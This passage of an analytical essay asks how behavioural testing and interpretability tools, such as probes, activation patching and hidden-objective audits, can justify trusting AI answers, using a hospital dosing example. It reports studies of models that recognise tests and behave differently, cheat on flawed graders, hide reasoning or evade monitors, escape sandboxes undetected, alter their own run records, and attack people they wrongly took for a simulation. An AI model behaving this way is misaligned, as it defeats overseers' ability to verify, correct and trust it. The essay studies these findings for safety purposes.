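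Street also accepts that natural selection made creatures good at noticing fires and predators. A creature that overlooks a predator may be eaten, so accuracy about predators helped creatures survive, whereas accuracy about very low-frequency electromagnetic waves would not have helped most of them.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make a similar point about predicting text. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about the companies she invests in. Distinguishing truth from falsehood might likewise help a model predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that it must, since accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some situations, and they regard the question as largely empirical. Step 2 is much more plausible for a stranger's birthday than for Einstein's, because knowing the stranger's helps a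 model predict hardly any texts, while knowing Einstein's helps with many.

### Where a belief comes from and how reliable it is

Critics of Street-style arguments often reply that a belief's origin and its reliability are separate questions. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* holds that such arguments confuse two readings of their central claim, one plausibly true but irrelevant to knowledge, the other relevant but false. The doctor's first step has the same fault. The pretraining formula made no reference to truth, but truth influenced the training texts because many of their writers had checked the facts, so a correct answer need not be a coincidence.

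Biologists distinguish ultimate explanations, which concern why a trait evolved, from proximate ones, which concern how it works in a living animal. According to Levy and Levy, in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, Andreas Mogensen argues that only proximate explanations could debunk moral beliefs, and that debunkers have confused the two. Applied to AI, this would mean that only the model's present computation matters, not its training history. That conclusion seems hasty, because a model's training is a large part of the reason it computes what it does, so someone who can't inspect the computation can still learn something about it from the training.

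Debunking arguments are also hard to limit to the beliefs one wants to attack. Kahane raises this problem for people who use evolution against particular moral views, since a parallel argument threatens evaluative beliefs far more widely. The doctor's argument has the same problem, because it applies as much to a chatbot's answers about the capital of France as to its answers about drug doses. It is very hard to believe that a chatbot names Paris correctly every time by coincidence.

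Origins do sometimes matter. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements (roughly, statements true by their meaning and statements true because of the facts). Those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might believe in the distinction because of where he had studied.

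Ronald Dworkin held that people with good reasons for a belief can count the upbringing that led them to it as luck. Vavova thinks this cannot be right in general. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should become less confident of it, and a student who finds that his favourite biology textbook is badly out of date should become less confident of what he learned from it. But irrelevant factors have influenced almost everything people believe, so such influence can't always be a reason for doubt. Vavova argues that learning about the influence is a reason for doubt when it is evidence of error.

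The text predictor is a lot like the student's textbook. If its training text ends in March, it is likely to be wrong about doses that changed in April, but the cutoff is no reason to doubt its answers about other doses. So if learning how the system was built gives reason to think that its past successes depended on something the next case may lack, the discovery is an undercutting defeater, which means it removes the record's support for an answer. The objection fails if the record already includes enough successes in cases where that thing was missing. If 200 of the hospital's questions had been about doses that changed after March, and the system had got nearly all of them right, what the doctor read would have given the committee little reason to worry.

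### A stand-in for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann describe a system that seemed to detect truth but was detecting something else. Other researchers had trained probes, small programs that estimate whether a sentence is true from the numbers inside a language model as it processes the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann built similar probes for Meta's model LLaMA 30b. They trained the probes on simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on scientific facts, which they had left out of the training. One probe classified 82.6% of these statements correctly.

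They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, but accuracy fell to 40.8%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Training new probes on the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to 52.6%.

The probe had apparently learned a stand-in that matched truth on the first set of sentences. If it had ignored the word "doesn't", it would have been right about a negated sentence only when it was wrong about the original, which was about 17% of the time. So the stand-in was probably more complicated than that. Levinstein and Herrmann list several that would have worked on the original data, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". They see no way to rule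 them all out by adding training examples, because people can only label sentences whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also commonly believed.

Levinstein and Herrmann discovered the problem without having to examine how the probe worked internally. They chose sentences on which a probe that tracked truth would give different answers from one that tracked a likely substitute.

### Two hypotheses and one test

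A calculation shows why the choice of questions can matter much more than their number. Suppose the hospital is considering a new product, which may track the truth about doses or may track a stand-in, such as the dose that most textbooks give. The committee initially considers these two hypotheses equally likely. Both predict 99% accuracy on the usual test, which covers common drugs whose doses have not changed for years. On unfamiliar cases, such as recently revised doses, the first predicts 97% accuracy and the second 70%.

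Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(\text{truth} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{stand-in} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{truth})}{P(\text{stand-in})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{truth})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{stand-in})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test, here 1. If the product gets 990 of 1,000 usual questions right, the last fraction is

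$$\frac{0.99^{990} \times 0.01^{10}}{0.99^{990} \times 0.01^{10}} = 1$$

The odds therefore stay even, and they would stay even after a million such questions. The committee's expected accuracy on unfamiliar cases remains halfway between the two predictions:

$$0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.835$$

The committee now tries 100 unfamiliar cases, and the product gets 96 right. Assuming that errors are independent, the last fraction becomes

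$$\left(\frac{0.97}{0.70}\right)^{96} \times \left(\frac{0.03}{0.30}\right)^{4} \approx 4{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

Each right answer multiplies the odds by about 1.39, and each wrong one divides them by 10. Even a few unfamiliar cases are more informative than any number of familiar ones.

| Result | Odds that the product tracks the truth | Expected accuracy on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 to 1 | 83.5% |
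| 990 of 1,000 usual questions right | 1 to 1 | 83.5% |
| 990,000 of 1,000,000 usual questions right | 1 to 1 | 83.5% |
| 10 of 10 unfamiliar cases right | 26 to 1 | 96.0% |
| 96 of 100 unfamiliar cases right | 4 billion to 1 | 97.0% |

The committee should take the doctor's discovery into account when it sets the odds, before the test, that the system tracks truth. If reading about next-word prediction persuades the committee that the chance of truth-tracking is only 20%, expected accuracy on unfamiliar cases drops from 83.5% to 75.4%, while on the usual cases it stays at 99%. The discovery therefore undermines the inference from the usual cases to the unfamiliar ones. But 96 right answers out of 100 on unfamiliar cases would outweigh it. Even someone who started with odds of one in a million that the system tracks truth would end up at about 4,000 to 1 in favour.

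Well-chosen behavioural tests can therefore substitute for mechanism-based evidence, as long as the hypotheses predict different behaviour that testers can observe. The committee would still need some idea of how the product works to choose the cases, since the doctor's reading suggested trying revised doses.

The figure of four billion also holds only if the two hypotheses are the only possibilities. If the product had got 86 of the 100 cases right, the formula would favour the stand-in by about 65 to 1. But 86 would be a surprising score on either hypothesis, so the committee should suspect another explanation. For example, the product might handle adults' doses well and children's badly.

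Some stand-ins for the truth are undetectable by any test the hospital could run. A product that tracks the official guidance will give the same answers as one that tracks the truth wherever the guidance is right. Where the guidance is wrong, the pharmacists would mark the wrong answer as correct. Ordinary testing also can't rule out that a model answers carefully only when it detects a test.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

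Doctors have long relied on treatments that they could test but not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium they were still uncertain why it stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should accept opaque AI on the same terms. He traces this reliance on experience back to Aristotle, who thought that someone who knows from experience that chicken is healthy may do better than someone who knows only the theory that lean meat is healthy.

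London's more unsettling examples are explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, but trials showed they were wrong. Another trial gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent the disease. The researchers stopped it early because those taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although someone presumably had a reason to expect each of them to work.

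If medical theories mislead this often, requiring doctors to choose an AI system they can explain over a more accurate one could lead to avoidable deaths. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build them. A hospital gains nothing from an accurate system that its doctors ignore. But the doctors' preference doesn't settle whether they would be right to distrust a well-tested system.

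A more serious objection is that a language model's record can go out of date faster than aspirin's. Aspirin tablets contain the same compound they did decades ago, and human bodies have hardly changed, so old trials remain informative. But a developer can replace a language model overnight, and the facts it has to get right can change even if the model doesn't. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, whereas a test like the hospital's measures only whether answers are correct.

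London anticipates much of this. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has been validated, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare it with standard care, and new checks as circumstances in clinics change. So his comparison with drugs supports fewer systems than it may seem to. A product that answers questions about doses could meet these requirements, but a general chatbot could not, because nobody can run a trial for everything people ask it.

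### Correlation and mechanism

Other philosophers think that medicine needs more than successful trials. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that the health sciences base causal claims on two kinds of evidence. According to a summary by the University of Kent, where Williamson works, establishing a causal claim typically requires evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, which can be a statistical association, and evidence that an appropriate mechanism explains the difference.

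One of London's examples shows why an association may not be enough. A program that predicted which patients would return to hospital treated a negative cocaine test as a sign of higher risk. A negative test presumably doesn't make anyone ill. Perhaps doctors order the test mostly for patients who already worry them. The association may be useful for prediction, but a hospital probably wouldn't reduce readmissions by no longer testing for cocaine.

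Critics object that the thesis is too strict. Doctors had good grounds for saying that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how it worked. Some critics would require only one of the two kinds of evidence. The history of mastectomy also suggests that a plausible mechanism can make people too confident in a treatment.

Russo and Williamson can reply that their thesis requires only evidence that some appropriate mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Doctors could be confident that aspirin acted on the body somehow. But a good randomised trial may be evidence of such a mechanism, because it makes other explanations of the patients' recovery unlikely. On this weaker reading, requiring evidence of a mechanism may add little when the trial is good enough.

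For a system with one narrow, well-tested use, London's approach fits AI better. A hospital can establish that "this product gives the right dose 99% of the time on our wards" by sampling answers there, because the claim isn't causal. Russo and Williamson's requirement becomes relevant when someone wants to go beyond the sample. A manager who says that the product will handle next year's revisions because it reads the current guidance is making a causal claim. An association between the product's answers and this year's guidance doesn't establish that claim, since a model that had learned this year's guidance in training would show the same association. The weaker reading of the requirement suits this claim well. The hospital needs evidence that something connects the answers to the guidance, which it could get by changing an entry in a test copy and checking whether the answer changes.

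### From success to mechanism

A defender of the text predictor might argue that this experiment is unnecessary because a system that has been right for years must already be tracking the truth, since nothing else would explain such a long run of success. Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about science when he said that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make its success a miracle.

Bas van Fraassen argued that successful theories are the ones scientists have kept. He compared them to mice, which run from cats because mice that didn't run have left no descendants. Selection can also produce an impressive record by chance. If 1,024 programs each answer ten yes-or-no questions at random, on average one will get all ten right, and a company that publishes only that program's results will seem to have a reliable program. The program would probably get several of ten new questions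 wrong. Developers choose which version of a model to release partly by its test scores, so a score that influenced the choice is weaker evidence than one from questions the developers had never used.

The kind of success matters too. A product may last for years because people enjoy using it. That reason for its success resembles Street's explanation of moral belief, and it is little evidence that the product is accurate. Even lasting accuracy may show little, since by the calculation above, ten years of right answers about doses that stayed the same would not change the odds.

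A period in which the facts changed is far more informative. If regulators revised 20 doses over a year and the product gave the new figure each time, the odds in favour of truth-tracking would rise by a factor of about 680, using the same predictions of 97% and 70%. The hospital could then be confident that something connected the product to the guidance. It might still not know whether the connection was a live search, a model the developer retrained every month, or an employee who typed in each change by hand, and the employee's resignation would matter only in the last case.

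## What can looking inside a system add to testing it?

Changing an entry in a test copy shows whether a product follows the guidance only if the product behaves in the experiment as it does on the ward. Suppose one product answers carefully only when a question looks like an exam question, while another always does. Pharmacists who set each product 1,000 exam questions will get identical records.

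*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this argument about hidden objectives, which are goals that a model pursues without revealing them. A model that conceals such a goal during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it. As in the Bayesian example, a longer test doesn't change the odds. But Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests can show that a model has some ability, or that its bias stays within a limit. The accuracy of a product that answers questions about doses is mostly this kind of testable property.

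Records of real use could expose a model that behaves well only in tests, but only if someone notices when it misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had models try to get out of simulated "sandboxes", environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The institute used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

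### How often models suspect a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects several figures from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, gives only 10–15% for the same model in behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. These percentages evidently depend heavily on which tests people use.

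Li and colleagues measured more directly how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which records came from tests. They report the results as AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

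In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. A model that considers this possibility may not be sure of it, but high rates have already made some tests hard to interpret. Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But these versions voiced so many suspicions of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model without substantial further experiments, according to the official description quoted in Ivanov's *igor ivanov's shortform*.

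Tests can still limit how often a model might misbehave if it fails to recognise some of them as tests. Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and always behaves well in those, but might misbehave in the others. If it behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, only the 40 or so it didn't recognise are informative. The 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't detect a test is then about 7%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 unrecognised tests would support. If the model recognised every test, the results would give no bound.

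### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

A model may detect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if detecting a test made them behave better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but giving it a purpose for the evaluation changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect purposes moved the rate in opposite directions.

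*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes a contrary case. On a task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The two sources may be compatible, because the added line both mentioned a test and hinted at what it measured. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of the traps in the post's own benchmark, but did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. This is the problem described in the identical-record argument, although peralice calls the results tentative and one task is thin evidence.

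Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of a simulation. It would therefore be a mistake to excuse bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real.

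Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices, by examining the model's internal states. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a particular choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) discusses these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic offers hardly any estimate of how the awareness changed those choices. The 43% could include both a model that double-checks a file because it suspects a test and one that hides a theft for the same reason.

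### Linear probes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation. Even the people who built the model need it because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to use internal evidence from linear probes, activation patching and comparisons of a model before and after training.

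A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies every number in the list by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which gives a single score. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for evaluation awareness in six openly available models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the activations at the last word of each prompt, subtracted the evaluator list from the real-user list, and averaged the 16 differences:

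$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right), \qquad s(x) = a(x)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of activations for prompt *x*, *v* is the average difference, and *s*(*x*) is the probe's score for a new prompt. Suppose the lists contained only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for the real-user prompts and (1, 1) for the evaluator prompts. The difference is (2, 0), so the second number does not affect the score. A new prompt with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2.8, close to the real-user average of 3, and one with activations (1.2, 0) scores 1.2, close to the evaluator average of 1.

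Heidari and colleagues then tried the probes on real conversations and on questions from a benchmark of honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models, though at some layers of some models the probes did worse than chance. So the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. The result doesn't show that the models use this information. Real conversations also differ from benchmark questions in both style and purpose.

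### Activation patching

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing its internal activations. Suppose they give a model two prompts that differ only in their dosing guidance. One allows 15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, the other 10 mg, and the model repeats whichever figure it received. The researchers save the activations from the 15 mg prompt. They then run the 10 mg prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one word and one layer with the saved ones. If the answer changes from 10 to 15, it depended on the activations at that point. By repeating this at other words and layers, the researchers can trace how the guidance affects the answer.

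Patching is an internal version of the hospital's experiment with the changed entry. It can show more than the experiment does, such as whether the figure passes through a step that also checks the patient's age. But if overwriting one place changes nothing, the information may have taken another route. Overwriting can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and its response may then be misleading.

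A related method, steering, adds a probe's direction to a model's activations. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the "evaluator" side, the models mentioned evaluation more openly, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore affects what models write. Strong steering also damaged some models' answers, and one model returned empty responses.

### Comparing a model before and after training

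Researchers can check when a feature appeared if they have copies of a model from several stages of its training, such as those published for the Olmo family of open models. Heidari and colleagues built the same probe for separating tests from real use at each stage of Olmo's training. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The base model's direction had a similarity of 0.72 or 0.83 to the later directions, depending on the model's size. After developers had fine-tuned the model on example answers, the similarity between stages was at least 0.998. So some ability to separate tests from real use was present before anyone trained the model to be a chatbot, and fine-tuning made it clearer.

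An auditor could use such a comparison to narrow a search. If something suspicious is in the later version but not the earlier one, the training between them is the obvious place to look. But the comparison won't reveal a problem that both versions share, and outsiders seldom have access to a commercial model's earlier versions.

### Looking for hidden objectives and lies

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known trial of these tools, an auditing game. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it had learned reward models score highly, including things no user would want. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send it messages and did not find the objective.

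Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as evidence that interpretability tools help, but its design doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of access to the training data. The successful teams had both, and they also learned a good deal by talking to the model and searching the data. Because the game used only one model, it could not show how often auditors would report a hidden objective where there was none. The researchers had also planted the objective, and one that arose by accident might be harder to find.

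Probes for deception have performed well in tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. Seth and Sankarapu report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When set to flag 1% of honest responses, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive ones.

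How useful a probe is depends on how common deception is. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 responses, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. The probe could still help someone who has time to read 1,100 responses but not 100,000. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested one model, measured the 1% false-positive rate on chats unrelated to deception, and concluded that the probes were not yet a robust defence.

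A deception probe also doesn't help detect mistakes that involve no deception, such as when the text predictor gives last year's dose because its training text contained it.

### Probes for truth

A hospital would get more use from a probe that detected whether an answer was true. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested in 2023 did well on simple statements, but not when the word "doesn't" was added. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) that using two directions instead of one largely solved the problem with negation. Language models seem to represent something that correlates with truth across many simple statements.

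A truth probe could still be detecting a stand-in for truth, such as what most texts assert. The two differ just after a drug's dose is revised, when for a day or two pharmacists know the new figure but almost every text contains the old one. But a model trained before the revision has no information about the new figure, so even an ideal probe could only show that the model represents the old one as true. If a model lacks a connection to the facts, looking inside it cannot supply one. A good truth probe could help when a model represents the right dose but states a different one, perhaps because the user seemed to want it.

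### Incomplete and unstable explanations

A probe finds only what its builders decide to look for. Researchers often train a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, to discover what a model represents without choosing in advance. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list that it has learned. This is necessary because a model can represent more concepts than it has activations, so a single activation usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts.

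Barez and colleagues include the instability of these features among the method's problems. If researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, they can get different features. So the features may still be useful, but one can't assume that they are the pieces the model is made of.

Simpler methods also often work better. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at practical tasks, and one in which they did worse than random baselines. They describe a shift at Google DeepMind from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to using whatever helps with a particular task. Anthropic's researchers have been more optimistic about using such tools to audit models.

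Incomplete coverage matters most when researchers want to show that a model has no hidden objective. If they can account for 90% of what the model computes and find nothing wrong, the objective could be in the other 10%. A search that finds no harmful mechanism is only as informative as it was thorough, although finding one can settle the question. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of the whole approach.

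### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is itself an output, so it may not show the mechanism that produced the answer. Marchal and colleagues warned that it may be an explanation made up for an answer that was already fixed.

Written reasoning is better evidence when the model could not have solved the problem without it. If a calculation is too long for the model to do internally, it has to write the steps down. Models now need written reasoning less than they did. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models it had tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still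 struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

Models also write differently when they expect to be read. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. What models write can also conflict with how they act. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people.

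Written reasoning is still worth reading. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs, their reasoning showed what they were doing. UK AISI considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Researchers can also check whether a step matters by changing it and letting the model continue. Suppose a model writes "the child weighs 20 kg". If changing this to 30 kg leaves the calculated dose the same, the sentence probably did not affect the answer.

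Heidari and colleagues compared what the models wrote with a probe's readings of their internal states. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model knew it was being evaluated, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted which responses did. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and in most of the models it was no better than the correlation for a random direction. The models may often have recognised a test without mentioning it, or the probe may have been measuring something other than recognition of a test. We can't tell which from this comparison alone.

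### Who tests the probe?

A probe's reading is useful only if the probe tends to be right, and people learn whether it does from its track record, such as the 95–99% of deceptive responses that the deception probes caught. A sceptic could therefore argue that mechanism-based evidence is just an indirect form of behaviour-based evidence. If so, a committee that distrusts a model's record would gain little by trusting a probe because of the probe's record.

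The sceptic is right that these instruments, like models, can be misled. Li and colleagues had models judge whether real conversations were tests, and found that 11.25% of the variation in scores was due to which model had written the replies. Every judging model rated conversations with a Claude model as the most like real use. An evaluator who compared scores without correcting for this would partly be measuring Claude's writing style.

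Researchers can check an instrument properly only where they already know the answer. This is difficult for evaluation awareness, because asking a model whether a conversation was a test doesn't reveal whether it noticed while answering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a known marker when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test. Researchers can then compare a probe's reading with the marker for each prompt. However, recognition trained into a model may not look the same inside as recognition that develops by itself.

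Even a short record of this kind can tell a committee something that the model's own record can't. Suppose a tool finds the planted objective in all 20 models on which auditors try it. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 14%, which is poor by the standards of a 1,000-question test. Suppose it also raises a false alarm for one clean model in ten. The committee thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and the tool finds nothing. Even if it misses 14% of hidden objectives, the chance falls to about

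$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.14}{0.01 \times 0.14 + 0.99 \times 0.90} \approx 0.16\%$$

A million tests that the model recognised as tests would have left the figure at 1%. The calculation assumes that accidental objectives are as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody yet knows whether they are.

Because interpretability tools need validation, evidence from inside a system also depends on a track record, but it still differs from the system's own track record. Engineers know how much weight steel can bear because they have loaded thousands of samples until they broke. That record comes from other pieces of steel, yet it lets engineers predict how a new bridge will behave under a load it has never carried. It supports that prediction much better than the fact that no lorry has fallen off the bridge so far. Interpretability tools could support similar predictions about AI systems if they had a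 comparable record, but at present their record covers only a few planted objectives and a few models.

Some evidence from inside a system needs hardly any track record. Copying activations from one run to another is a simple operation that anyone with access can follow step by step. If it changes the answer from 10 mg to 15 mg, the copied numbers made a difference in that run, and no statistics are needed to show it. But a researcher who calls those numbers "the model's representation of the guidance" and expects them to play the same role in later runs does need a track record.

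A tool's track record can also stop applying once developers train a model against the tool. If they keep training until a deception probe no longer flags the model, the model may have become honest, or it may now deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe's earlier successes can't settle which happened, because they came from models that hadn't been trained against it. An auditor would need to withhold at least one tool from the developers, just as a tester withholds some questions.

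## What should a decision to deploy rest on?

No matter how many tests and probes a hospital runs, some doubt about the text predictor will remain, and the hospital must eventually decide whether to use it on the wards. Developers and regulators face the same kind of decision before they release a model or allow its release.

### What the three theories require

Goldman, Burge and Lackey wrote about beliefs rather than product approval, but their accounts have different consequences for developers and regulators.

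If Goldman is right, a developer's main duty is to make the system reliable where people will use it. A patient's belief in its output can then be justified even if the patient never hears how it was tested. A regulator can't observe reliability directly, so it needs evidence from the conditions in which people will use the system. Watson for Oncology's success in American hospitals, for example, was poor evidence of how it would perform in Danish ones. Citing Goldman, Marchal and colleagues hold that an AI system can give justified outputs if it reliably tracks the truth, even without understanding it. But they want more than a good record, including answers that people can test and refute.

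Under Burge's account, the developer bears the burden of proof. It is doubtful whether a chatbot is a rational source, so nobody has a default right to believe it. The developer therefore can't argue that a regulator should approve its chatbot merely because nobody has found a fault in it.

Lackey requires that a system be reliable and that its users have access to reasons to trust it. Suppose a developer tests a product thoroughly but keeps the report secret. The product may be as reliable as the developer believes, but a nurse who hasn't heard about the tests has little reason to trust it. On this view, the developer should publish its results in a form that nurses, or pharmacists they trust, can use. A regulator's approval could also give a nurse reason to trust the product, if she can find out which uses it covers.

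A hospital could satisfy all three accounts by testing the product on its own wards and telling staff the results. But none of the accounts specifies how reliable a system must be, which depends on the benefit of right answers and the harm from wrong ones.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Let *B* be the benefit of relying on a right output, *C* the cost of relying on a wrong one, and *p* the chance that the output is right. Relying on the system is better on average than not using it if

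$$pB - (1-p)C > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system only has to be right more than half the time. If the benefit *B* is 1 and the harm *C* is 200, it has to be right more than 200/201 of the time, or about 99.5%. The 3/*n* rule then gives the number of test questions it must answer without an error for the 95% upper bound on its error rate to be low enough.

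| Cost of a wrong output, if a right one is worth 1 | Chance of being right must exceed | Error rate must be below | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 62 |
| 200 | 99.50% | 0.50% | 601 |
| 2,000 | 99.95% | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| 20,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 60,000 |

A thousand tests without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.3%. That is low enough if *C* is 200, but if *C* is 2,000 the hospital needs about 6,000 error-free tests. The two medical systems made ten errors each, so their true error rate could be as high as 1.83%. At that rate, the hospital should rely on them only where a wrong answer does less than about 50 times as much harm as a right one does good.

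These numbers depend on the assumptions that the test questions resemble the ones nurses will ask, that errors are independent, that the pharmacists score every answer correctly, and that the system stays the same and behaves in tests as it does in use. Putting the upper bound into the rule instead of a best estimate is also a cautious choice. Someone who starts with no opinion about the error rate and uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula would put the chance of a right answer after 1,000 clean tests at 1,001/1,002. By that formula, about 2,000 clean tests would be enough for a *C* of 2,000. Neither number is wrong, but the larger one suits a hospital that would rather reject a good product than accept a bad one.

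The rule also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Suppose one wrong answer in 100 is an overdose that does 200,000 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and the rest are harmless. On average, a wrong answer then does 2,000 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so 6,000 tests without an error would be enough if the hospital knew that overdoses make up one error in 100. The hospital can't learn that share from a test without errors. If it doesn't already know the share, it would have to test for overdoses directly, which would take about 600,000 answers.

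The hospital should measure *B* and *C* against what would happen without the product. If nurses already look up doses and almost never get them wrong, a right answer from the product may save only a minute. The gains and losses may also fall on different people, as when the hospital saves staff time but a patient suffers an overdose. A favourable average doesn't settle whether that is fair to the patient.

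Checks on a system's answers can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose a nurse compares each answer with the official guidance and catches nine out of ten wrong answers. If the caught errors do no harm, the average harm from a wrong answer falls from 2,000 to 200, and 1,000 tests without an error are enough. But if the comparison takes as long as looking up the dose without the product, the product's benefit disappears.

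### Claims that tests can and cannot support

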